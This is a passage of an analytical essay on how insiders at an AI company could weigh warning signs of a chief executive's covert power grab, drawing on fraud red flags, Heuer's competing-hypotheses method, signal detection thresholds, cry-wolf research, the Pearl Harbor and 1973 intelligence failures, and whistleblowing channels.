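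"Three red flags" therefore means very little unless the reader knows how long the list was. Deshmukh, Romine and Siegel (1997) complained in *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags* that the authoritative guidance for auditors listed many red flags without explaining how to measure or combine them. The Institute for Security and Technology's loss-of-control framework also sets warning levels partly by counting indicators, but it has only seven. At the same 10% rate, three or more of them would appear in under 3% of innocent quarters.

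Raising the number of indicators required for an alarm is a poor fix if, as Grabo expected, only a fraction of those on the list appear. Suppose a plot raises the probability of five of the 30 indicators to 60% each and leaves the other 25 at their usual 10%. The table compares four rules using these invented figures.

| Rule for an alert | Quarters with a plot that it flags | Innocent quarters that it flags | Likelihood ratio |
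|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of the 30 indicators | 96% | 59% | 1.6 |
| Any 8 of the 30 | 14% | 0.8% | 18 |
| Any 3 of the 5 that the plot affects | 68% | 0.9% | 80 |
| 3 particular indicators, named in advance | 22% | 0.1% | 216 |

The second and third rules raise about the same number of false alarms, but the third catches nearly five times as many plots because it ignores the 25 irrelevant indicators.

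A weighted score, such as Bell and Carcello's fraud model, can do the same thing by degrees. If the indicators are independent, the right weight for each is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios. An indicator equally common in guilty and innocent companies gets a weight of zero. In this example the five useful indicators would all have the same weight, so the weighted score would amount to counting them.

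AI companies have no past cases from which to estimate weights, so someone would have to choose the five indicators by reasoning about what a plot needs. If that reasoning is wrong and a plot affects none of the five, the third rule flags quarters with and without a plot equally often, which makes it worthless. Requiring three specific indicators is riskier still, since it misses 78% of plots even when the reasoning is right. The best compromise is probably to choose a handful of indicators that several scenarios share and raise an alert when any three appear.

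### Patterns that appear afterwards

Thirty indicators make 4,060 groups of three. Each group has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in full in an innocent quarter, so on average about four groups will. Anyone who looks through the records afterwards will probably find a complete group and can then think of a plot to explain it. The one-in-a-thousand figure and the ratio of 216 based on it apply only to a group named beforehand.

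Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, studied why the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 surprised the United States, even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes and Washington predicted most of Japan's diplomatic moves. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her conclusion that Americans missed the signals amid the noise. The messages that pointed to the attack were easy to pick out afterward, but beforehand they had several possible meanings and arrived among many others that pointed elsewhere.

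Wohlstetter's idea of noise explains the many missed warnings without a plot. They look damning to someone who forgets how many other messages there were, and some people went further and claimed that President Roosevelt had deliberately let the attack happen.

An AI company would face this problem after any scandal. If a chief executive turned out to have lied to the board, colleagues would remember odd meetings from the past three years as clues. Those memories would be a bad guide to how often plotters show each sign, for the same reason that the fraud examiners' recollections are. A CIA chapter on hindsight (1999) warns that analysts overrate their own past judgements, that other people underrate those judgements, and that both biases may be impossible to overcome. A dated note of what people thought at the time at least limits this distortion.

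Imagining a plot in detail also makes it seem more likely. According to *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter in a CIA handbook for analysts, people who work through an unlikely scenario usually end up taking it a little more seriously. Anyone who builds a list of indicators from the OpenBrain story will therefore become more suspicious before seeing any evidence, so they should write down their starting probability before they begin.

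A formal model can limit some of these habits. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies a Bayesian model to Pearl Harbor. The model estimates the probabilities of what the enemy might be doing, updates them with each signal, and compares the harm of a false alert with the harm of waiting. In their analysis, the Japanese fleet's radio silence was quite informative, but people misread it at the time. The probability of any particular attack stayed fairly low, but the consequences were so serious that the reasoning might still have been useful to decision makers. Blum and Paté-Cornell chose their inputs knowing that the attack had happened, so their model is better evidence that silence can be informative than that an analyst in 1941 would have given the warning.

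### Making the explanations compete

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) offers the best-known remedy for premature certainty. Richards Heuer wrote the articles in it for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. He thought most analysts picked the answer that seemed right, checked whether the evidence supported it, and stopped there. But most of that evidence usually supports other answers equally well.

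Heuer's alternative was the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst starts by listing every reasonable explanation, preferably with a group of people who think differently, and then lists the evidence and arguments, including things that ought to have happened and didn't. Next, the analyst makes a table with explanations across the top and evidence down the side, and goes along each row, checking whether that item is consistent with each explanation. An item that fits every explanation has no value for choosing among them, just as a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer called an item's value for choosing among explanations its *diagnosticity*.

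After deleting the useless rows, the analyst goes down the columns and tries to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the best, however much evidence supports it. The analyst then checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or faked. Finally, the analyst reports the likelihood of every explanation and names future events that would show the conclusion was wrong.

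Here is a small invented table for an AI company.

| Evidence | Covert power grab | Response to a breach | Secret product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive uses a new model outside the logs | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Outside testers get less time | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The security team has no record of a breach | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
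| The access continues a month after the product launch | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The first two rows can be dropped, although an insider would probably find them the most alarming. The last two count against the innocent explanations. Nothing counts against a power grab, so that explanation ranks first.

That result should make the insider suspicious of the table. It leaves out a dull explanation that may well be the most likely, which is that nobody remembered to cancel the access. Heuer knew that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. A longer list of explanations won't fix another problem, though. Hardly anything is inconsistent with a secret plot, because a competent plotter hides the signs of it, so a method that counts only contrary evidence will tend to favour plots. Heuer's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, advises analysts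 not to reject the possibility of deception until they have disproved it, or at least searched systematically and found nothing. That is reasonable advice about a hostile army, but in a company it could prolong a suspicion for years.

The table leaves out base rates, so it treats a power grab and a forgotten permission as equally likely at the start, though forgotten permissions are far more common. Heuer's optional refinement, which solves most of this problem, is to fill each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. In the power-grab column this is the hit rate, and in the other columns it is the false-alarm rate under each innocent explanation. If the analyst also gives each explanation a starting probability, they can use Bayes' rule to compare all the explanations at once. Pieces of evidence with a shared cause would still need a joint probability,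 because multiplying the cells in a column assumes that they are independent.

### What happened when researchers tested the method

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain adopted Heuer's method widely before anyone had tested it properly. In an early experiment in 2008, with only 24 participants, the method reduced bias towards a first idea only among people with no experience of analysis.

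Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger test with 50 British intelligence analysts. A randomly chosen half had half a day's training in the method and used it on the task, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each fact was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, treating the facts as independent, he had a 46% chance of belonging to a tribe called the Conda and at most a 31% chance of belonging to any other.

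Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer, so the method made no detectable difference to accuracy. Only three trained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 untrained ones. The method has no step for base rates, and people following it seem to have left them out. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that the trained group's probabilities were also marginally less accurate and less consistent with one another. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained one.

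The trained analysts did do some things better. Twenty considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes, compared with eight of the others, and 15 checked whether their conclusion depended on a few assumptions, compared with one. But most ignored Heuer's central rule of judging by contrary evidence alone. Only five followed it, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides, which is closer to what Bayes' rule requires.

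Defenders of the method can object that these analysts averaged only 14 months' experience, and that 25 people in each group is too few to detect a modest benefit. The task also supplied all four explanations, so it could not test whether the method helps people think of ones they would have missed. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with tidy evidence is unlikely to help with the messier evidence in real problems. This is persuasive about weighing evidence, but less so about thinking of explanations.

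Karvetski and Mandel then tried messier evidence on 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. Participants judged six cases about a suspect's possible links to a gang, using vague terms such as "likely" and reports from two informants of varying reliability. Those who used Heuer's method were no more consistent than those who had no method. Participants also tended to treat a report with an even chance of being true as support for what it asserted, when it should have left their suspicion unchanged. People could easily make a similar mistake with an office rumour.

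Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared Heuer's method with one that took people through Bayes' rule in steps. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them deal with overlapping evidence. When two clues always appeared together, so that the second added nothing, users of Heuer's method tended to score both as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made this worse. Multiplying three ratios after a security breach is the same mistake, and a table with one row per sign seems to encourage it. Adjusting each person's probabilities afterwards so that they added up correctly, and combining the judgements of several people, did improve accuracy.

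Two more studies looked at whether people were as biased as the method assumes. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose further questions. Both the students who had learned the method and those who had only read about bias mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports that most of the Dutch military analysts in the study weighed evidence on both sides without being told to. Those who relied only on contrary evidence, as Heuer recommended, paid less attention to how credible the evidence was.

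Training in Bayes' rule has a slightly better record. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), Mandel taught 43 analysts to lay out a problem as a tree of cases, much like the counts of chief executives above. The share who consistently chose the option they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% after it. Mandel tested them immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

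None of these experiments involved an employee judging a chief executive, but they support using Heuer's first steps, which take little effort, to get people to list rival explanations and notice which evidence would separate them. His scoring rule is a bad way to reach a verdict, particularly when the suspected wrongdoing is rare and those who suspect it can explain away contrary evidence. It is better to estimate the probabilities, including the base rate, and ask someone else to look for overlaps in the evidence.

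### What a combination has to show

The arithmetic and the experiments suggest that a set of signs should meet four conditions before anyone treats it as much stronger evidence than the strongest sign in it. Applying these conditions to AI companies is new, and nobody has tested them there.

The signs should come from separate sources. If one colleague reports all three, and there is a 2% chance that a person in that position would invent or badly misread them, an innocent leader will look guilty at least 2% of the time. The joint ratio then can't exceed 50, however damning the story is. Karvetski and Mandel cite the informant codenamed Curveball, whose invented account of Iraqi biological weapons was a significant part of the case for the 2003 invasion. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model includes the reliability of each source as a separate unknown, so doubt about a source weakens everything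 it supplied. In a company, a permission record, a tester's contract and a colleague's account would count as three sources, while three people who had heard the same story would count as only one source.

The signs also need different innocent explanations to count separately. For each pair, the insider can ask what single event would produce both, then find out whether it happened. A rushed launch would explain both a shortened test and a hasty grant of access, but not why someone closed a security alert without giving a reason. If the insider can't rule out a shared cause, it is prudent to count the signs it would explain as a single sign.

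The order of events should also fit the scenario. Three unrelated events can happen in six orders, so if innocent events occur in random order, one set in six will match an order written down beforehand. If a plot always follows that order, a match multiplies the likelihood ratio by six. If plots follow it only half the time, a match multiplies the ratio by three. Dates can also rule out an innocent cause, since a permission granted two months before a breach can't have been a response to it. This is another reason to keep the kind of chronology Grabo recommended.

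Last, the suspicion should lead to a prediction that could turn out false. In the breach example, three signs left the insider at 5.6%. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the special access would outlast the incident in 90% of plots and 20% of honest cases. The insider writes this down and waits. If the access continues, the ratio is 4.5 and the suspicion rises to about 21%. If it ends, the ratio is 0.125 and the suspicion falls below 1%, lower than where it started. Some people would take the second result to mean that the plotter noticed the scrutiny and covered the tracks. If they would be equally suspicious either way, the check has a likelihood ratio of 1 for them and they learn nothing from it.

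## How strong the evidence must be before raising an alarm

An insider whose suspicion has reached 21% can use a rule from signal detection theory to decide what to do. Engineers worked out the mathematics in the early 1950s for picking electronic signals out of noise, and psychologists applied it to people trying to hear faint tones. A listener who wants to catch every tone will say "yes" more often than a cautious one with equally good hearing, so the number of correct answers depends on caution as well as hearing.

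### Two overlapping curves

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains signal detection theory with a simplified example about glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. Healthy eyes in the example have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats every reading above 30 as suspect will miss some disease and alarm some healthy people. Lowering the cutoff to 20 catches more disease but alarms more healthy people. No cutoff eliminates both errors, because the two groups overlap.

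The evidence about a chief executive could go on a similar scale, from reassuring to alarming. Suppose honest chief executives form one bell curve on that scale, and plotters form another of the same width, closer to the alarming end. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's width), is called *d-prime*. You can calculate it from any pair of hit and false-alarm rates. In the invented example of unmonitored access, 10% of honest executives are beyond the threshold, so the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above their peak. It is 0.25 standard deviations below the plotters' peak, because 60% of plotters are beyond it. Adding the two distances gives a d-prime of about 1.5.

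Moving the threshold leaves d-prime unchanged. With the same evidence, a strict insider who accepts a false-alarm rate of only 1% will catch 21% of plotters, and a lenient one who accepts 30% will catch 84%. A graph of the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Changing the threshold only moves a person along the curve, while better evidence raises the whole curve.

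Swets and his co-authors show why this matters with an example from breast cancer screening. A strict threshold finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy women, while a lenient one finds 95 and wrongly flags 50. A radiologist using the lenient threshold may look more skilled to a patient with cancer and less skilled to a healthy one. But nearly all the difference is in caution, since d-prime, which measures skill, is about 1.7 for the strict threshold and 1.6 for the lenient one.

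Accuracy can improve too. In one study that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists rated mammograms on a list of features chosen with specialists, and a statistical rule turned the ratings into a probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the share of cancers they caught rose from 67% to 80%. An AI company has no past cases from which to build such a rule, so it would have to rely mostly on better records.

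### The rule for the best threshold

As with the M-score's cutoff, the best threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. If the probability of wrongdoing is p, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and staying silent has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. The alarm is worthwhile when silence would cost at least as much. Combining this with Bayes' rule gives:

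act if likelihood ratio ≥ odds against wrongdoing × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived a fuller version in 1954 that also includes the benefits of correct decisions. The short version gives the same answer if the "cost of a miss" means everything lost by failing to act when the suspicion is true, and the "cost of a false alarm" means everything lost by acting when it is false.

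At a base rate of 1%, the odds against wrongdoing are 99 to 1. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 99 ÷ 20, or about 5. Unmonitored access, which we gave an invented ratio of 6, would be just enough. If a miss is only twice as bad, the required ratio is about 50, and unmonitored access falls far short. At a base rate of 0.1%, the required ratios are about 50 and 500.

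Someone who has already estimated the probability of wrongdoing can use a simpler form of the rule that leaves out the base rate. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, raising the alarm becomes worthwhile at a probability of 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. If a miss is twice as bad, the threshold is 33%.

When evidence is weak and plotters are rare, even the best possible threshold can miss nearly all of them. Suppose an insider has a d-prime of 1.5 and the base rate is 1%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold catches 39% of plotters and flags 3.5% of honest executives. If a miss is only twice as bad, it catches about 4% of plotters. Doubling d-prime to 3 would raise that 4% to 58%, a much larger gain than arguing about the threshold would achieve.

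Many people weigh misses against false alarms without noticing. CREATE (2022), a report on aviation security from a research centre at the University of Southern California, observes that officials who decide how to screen passengers implicitly assume how many false alarms a miss is worth. An insider who finds unmonitored access, accepts the 1% base rate and says nothing is likewise treating a miss as less than 16.5 times as bad as a false alarm. They may well be right, but the figure is easier to check once someone has written it down.

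### A different threshold for each response

"Raising an alarm" could mean anything from writing in a notebook to calling a newspaper. Swets and colleagues note that a person choosing among several actions can set several thresholds on the same scale. The table below gives such thresholds for an insider at an AI company. The cost ratios are invented, and nobody has tested this set of thresholds.

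| Response | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed at a 1% base rate | At a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep dated notes | 2,000 | 0.05% | None | None |
| Ask a routine question | 200 | 0.5% | None | 5 |
| Seek confidential advice | 20 | 4.8% | 5 | 50 |
| Report a suspected plot to the board or a regulator | 5 | 17% | 20 | 200 |
| Refuse to work on the project | 2 | 33% | 50 | 500 |
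| Accuse the chief executive in public | 0.25 | 80% | 400 | 4,000 |

"None" means the response is worthwhile before any sign has appeared. In the earlier breach example, three signs with a shared cause raised the suspicion to 5.6%, which on these figures justifies a confidential conversation with a lawyer but not a report. When the special access continued after the breach ended, the suspicion rose to 21%, and a report became reasonable.

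The harm from a miss gets smaller further down the table because each row should count only the harm that its response could prevent. A public accusation adds little if a report to the board would have stopped the plot anyway. The harm from being wrong gets larger. A mistaken question causes a moment's awkwardness, but a mistaken accusation can ruin an innocent person, and the accuser may lose a job or a lawsuit. Boards face the same problem, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

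The strength of evidence needed also depends on how much time is left to act. Someone who asks a question today can still report tomorrow, so waiting for better evidence is often sensible. But *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes a point after which warnings lose their value because nobody has time to act on them, and gives the last-minute messages before Pearl Harbor as an example. An insider who knows that a suspect model goes into wide use on Friday should accept weaker evidence on Thursday than they would have a month earlier.

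Insiders can often avoid the higher thresholds by making a smaller claim. An engineer who is told to switch off monitoring without the required approval can refuse for that reason alone, without estimating the probability of a coup, and can be almost certain that the approval is missing. Similarly, "this access has no recorded approval" could be 99% likely to be true when "the chief executive is planning to seize power" is 5% likely. The board can check the smaller claim, and an honest executive can answer it without having to deny a plot.

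### Whether catastrophic stakes justify any alarm

Some people would object that the cost ratios in the table are too low. If a covert power grab could put a whole country under one person's control permanently, a miss might be 1,000 or a million times as bad as a false alarm. The history of warning offers some support for this. Grabo's list of recurring problems in intelligence work begins with the neglect of unlikely but very dangerous threats.

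If missing a plot is 1,000 times as bad as raising a false alarm, and the base rate of plots is 1%, the rule requires a likelihood ratio of only 0.1. Under this rule, an insider should raise the alarm without any sign of a plot, and even after finding evidence that cuts the odds of one almost tenfold. The same would be true for every chief executive in the industry, every day. Even at a base rate of 0.1%, the required ratio is about 1, so an insider would still need essentially no evidence.

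The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if alarms are independent and people take each one equally seriously, however many came before it. In a company, this is false for several reasons.

If a board receives 100 alarms a year and can investigate only ten, a true alarm has only a one in ten chance of doing any good. That cuts the expected benefit of raising it to a tenth and the effective cost ratio from 1,000 to 100. An alarm also takes time that the board could have spent on a better one.

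An insider who considers one case at a time underestimates the harm to innocent people. At a 1% base rate, a policy of raising the alarm on any sign means accusing about 99 honest people for each plotter. Companies would lose good leaders, and cautious people would avoid the job. A false alarm could even contribute to a catastrophe, for example if it removed the person holding back a more reckless colleague. An insider who weighs the catastrophe an alarm might prevent therefore has to consider any it might cause.

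A very low threshold is also easy to exploit. If any sign triggers an alarm, a rival executive or a competitor can set one off whenever it suits them. A plotter could also stage a few suspicious events that have innocent explanations, let colleagues raise the alarm, and then prove them wrong, making it hard for those colleagues to get anyone to listen later.

High stakes are still a good argument for precautions that don't depend on suspicion. If it is worth acting before any warning sign appears, it makes sense to use measures that apply to everyone and accuse no one, such as the tamper-proof oversight and shared approvals that the AI Futures Project recommends. The daily burden of these measures is small compared with the serious damage each accusation does.

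### What false alarms do to the people who hear them

The argument about credibility depends on the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after false alarms. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, much of it from tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different records of false alarms. After allowing for other differences, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the share of warnings that proved false was one standard deviation higher. They also estimated that forecasters could not save lives by raising or lowering the warning threshold, because the gains from better detection and the losses from extra false alarms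 roughly cancelled out.

Deaths are only an indirect measure of whether people took shelter. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 households after 17 weather events, usually within a few weeks, that asked what people had done. People were less likely to have acted in counties with more false alarms, with about 18% lower odds for each extra ten percentage points of false warnings. Yet people had little idea how many warnings were false. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, and those ratings did not predict what they did. The response rate was only 11%, and older people and women were overrepresented.

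*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reached a different conclusion, using four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to do so. The results may differ because warnings there were unreliable almost everywhere. On average, about 87% of a respondent's local warnings had been false, so the surveys included few people who were used to reliable warnings.

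Places with different false alarm rates also differ in housing, income and storms, so comparing them can't settle whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. Experiments avoid this problem. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports one by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a freeze. They were less likely to follow a computer's advice when it gave nine more false alarms, so that 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt proved unnecessary. The effect was moderate.

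Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a similar test with members of the British public. Over ten imaginary seasons, people chose how many points to spend on protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, the researchers randomly gave some people accurate forecasts, in which about 28% of warnings were false, and others alarmist forecasts, in which about 57% were false. People who had seen more false alarms spent less after a warning, but this effect was small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast. Whichever forecasts they had seen before, people spent more when the stated chance of extreme weather was higher.

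Even true alarms can wear people out. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, matched more than 3,000 air-raid alerts to the movements of 17 million phones. People hurried to shelter in the first months but responded much less by late summer. The decline was largest where people had spent the longest under alert. It also appeared where the alerts were of higher quality, so it was not due to people learning that the alerts were unreliable. The researchers estimate that a sustained response would have avoided a further 8% to 15% of civilian casualties.

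Together, the studies make a moderate cry-wolf effect likely, but none of them concerns a board that hears accusations about its own chief executive. The effect could be stronger there, because the same few directors hear every alarm and know who raised it, whereas a household rarely knows the forecaster. It could also be weaker, since directors have a duty to listen. The experiment with seasonal forecasts suggests that stating a probability is an easy way to protect against the effect. A harmless outcome doesn't refute the claim "I think there is a one in ten chance that this is serious."

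### Israel in 1973

The best-known case of crying wolf in warning intelligence began in the spring of 1973, when Israel received signs that Egypt was preparing to attack. Military leaders ordered the Blue-White alert, called up reservists and spent heavily on readiness. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely, and no war came.

In late September, Egypt announced an exercise near the Suez Canal for 1 to 7 October. It had held exercises there before, and the large convoys arriving at night were consistent with another one. On 5 October Israeli military intelligence circulated a long list of signs that Egypt and Syria were ready to attack. Israel's leaders still hesitated to mobilise the reserves, partly because of the cost to the economy and partly, according to Ikani, because they feared it might push Egypt and Syria into preparing for war. Egypt and Syria attacked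 the next day, Yom Kippur.

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, intended to attack in May but postponed the war because Syria wanted time to absorb new Soviet weapons. The May alarm was therefore not simply false, although the usual lesson is that an expensive false alarm made everyone slow in October. Ynetnews' *Despite opening fiasco, Yom Kippur War ended in an overwhelming military victory* says that the May alert weakened the army. Zeira had correctly predicted that there would be no war in May, but for the wrong reason. That probably did more damage than an ordinary mistake, because it gave people grounds to trust his judgement the next time.

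*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* disputes even the mobilisation. It argues from records of the time that Israel called up reservists in May for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and that its other steps were longer-term measures. If this is right, the crying-wolf story loses much of its basis.

The American misjudgement is also evidence against the May mobilisation being the main cause. US analysts also judged that there would be no attack, though the US had not paid for any mobilisation. An official post-mortem found that the signs had been "plentiful" and "ominous", according to The Intercept (2023). Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, was giving a briefing on how unlikely a war was when he heard about the invasion on the radio. Israel had shared its information with the CIA in the spring, so the lack of an attack then may have reassured the Americans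 too, but the cost of calling up reservists can't have influenced them.

A theory that analysts called the "conception" may better explain the Israeli error. It held that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Egypt had arguably met its condition that April, when Libyan and Iraqi aircraft arrived there. Deception also contributed. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) reports that an Israeli army investigation found that Egypt and Syria, knowing how much Israel relied on deterrence, had fed Israel false information about how much they feared it.

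Historians also disagree about whether intelligence officials or politicians were to blame, according to *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2022). On 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. The leaders who relied on their department didn't know this because they saw a single estimate, which hid the disagreement.

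Israel did take less drastic steps that day. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) recounts that the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines. This was a graded response of the kind in the table above, but it was too little, because calling up the reserves was such a large step beyond a full alert of the regular army that the leaders wanted near certainty before taking it. A company that could only choose between a quiet word and a dismissal would have the same trouble, which is a reason to create intermediate steps in advance, such as an outside review of access records or a temporary limit on one executive's permissions.

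### Judging an alarm afterwards

The May alert shows how hard it can be to sort alarms into hits and false alarms. Ikani argues that warnings succeed or fail by degrees, and judges them on whether the analysis was accurate and in time, whether it reached the people who could act, and whether they took it seriously. By those criteria, the warning in October 1973 was a partial success. Most of the specialists were right, but their view did not reach the leaders, who were reluctant to hear it, so calling it all an intelligence failure would lead to the wrong fixes.

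A successful alarm can also look false, because the person it was about may abandon the plan. If a director asks about an unexplained permission and the chief executive quietly gives it up, nobody may learn whether there was a plot. Counting such cases as false alarms would make the people who raise them seem less reliable than they are, but counting them as successes would be worse, because any alarm that no wrongdoing followed could then be called a success.

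Whether people believe a warning also depends on earlier warnings that had little to do with it. In early 2022, American intelligence correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine and described the invasion in detail. Ikani notes that France and Germany doubted the warning, largely because of the mistaken American claims about Iraq two decades before. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. French and German officials were professionals with strong reason to weigh the new evidence on its merits, so they are a better comparison for a board of directors than households hearing a siren.

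It seems fairer to judge an alarm by the evidence available at the time. Many of the people Trainor and colleagues telephoned already thought this way. About 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed, and 35% as a warning issued without good reason. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about their warnings, since this can reduce scepticism.

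Before reporting, an insider can write down the probability of wrongdoing in their dated notes. Over several years, a board could then judge its informants by comparing their probabilities with what it later found. If an informant made ten reports, each giving a 10% chance of wrongdoing, about nine should turn out to have innocent explanations. If all ten turned out to be true, the informant would have been understating the danger.

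## Bringing together signs that different people hold

In the earlier examples, one insider saw three signs: a chief executive's unmonitored access to a new model, a gap in the monitoring records, and a cut in outside testers' time. At a real company, three different people would probably see them. A systems administrator would see the access, a security engineer the gap, and whoever deals with the testers the cut in their time.

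With the same invented figures (a 1% starting suspicion and a likelihood ratio of 6 for each sign), each of them would put the chance of a plot at about 5.7%. By the thresholds in the earlier table of responses, that justifies seeking confidential advice but not reporting to the board. If the signs are independent, any two would raise the chance to about 27%, which does justify a report, and all three would raise it to about 69%. Unless these people shared what they knew, nobody in the company would have good reason to raise the alarm, even though the signs together would justify serious concern.

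AI companies use *compartmentation*, which means giving people only the information their own work requires, so that a spy or a careless employee can't give away much. Honest companies need it, and they will want more of it as their models become more valuable. But it also means that only the leaders can see into every compartment. OpenBrain's chief executive exploits this when he asks a few employees each for a little access and tells them to keep quiet.

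Intelligence services handle this problem with a warning staff, a small group that receives everything the other departments collect and searches it for signs of an attack. No AI developer seems to have such a staff watching its own leaders, so its employees would have to bring their signs together some other way.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. No single group exposed most of them. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

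In 82% of the cases where the name of the employee who exposed the fraud became known, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, which matters most in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in the others.

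Tips are also the most common way fraud is detected in the ACFE's surveys of fraud examiners. In the 2024 edition, 43% of cases came to light through a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees. External auditors found 3% of cases.

These figures cover only frauds that somebody found, so they can't show who would have caught the others. Fraud also has victims, such as investors and insurers, who have a motive to investigate. The victims of a covert power grab might not know about it until it had succeeded, so detection would depend even more on employees.

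### Comparing notes

The simplest way to combine the three signs is for the three employees to talk. This might settle the matter quickly, because one of them may know an innocent explanation for what another saw. But talking can also make their accounts less independent, and so weaker as combined evidence. Once the administrator has described the odd access, the security engineer will probably remember the gap in the records as more sinister than it seemed at the time. If a fourth colleague then repeats both stories, people may mistake that colleague for another witness.

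Employees can help keep their accounts independent by writing down what they know before they talk to each other. Each would record what they saw themselves, when they saw it, what other people told them, and any harmless explanation they can think of. If three notes describe the same log entry, they count as one sign. Nobody has tested this at an AI company, but police keep witnesses apart for the same reason.

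An employee who asks around also takes a risk, because a colleague may believe the cover story and report the questions to the people running the supposed investigation.

### Channels inside the company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an official channel where certain employees can report dangers anonymously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter.

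A director who reads those summaries sees reports from several compartments together, much as a warning staff does. The people who run the channel can also check each report against the company's records more quickly than any outsider can.

The channel may lead to the people under suspicion. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* examined OpenAI's published policy in late 2025 and found that reports went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any complaint. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by keeping the summary from any officer or director whom a report accuses. But an employee who follows the earlier advice to make a small, checkable claim, such as "these logs are missing", accuses nobody, so the summary of that report would go to every officer and director, including the chief executive.

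Quarterly summaries may also be too slow. OpenBrain's chief executive took about a month to gather his permissions.

Three anonymous reports might come from three people or from one person writing three times. The operator can reduce this uncertainty by asking each reporter, through the channel they used, how they know what they reported.

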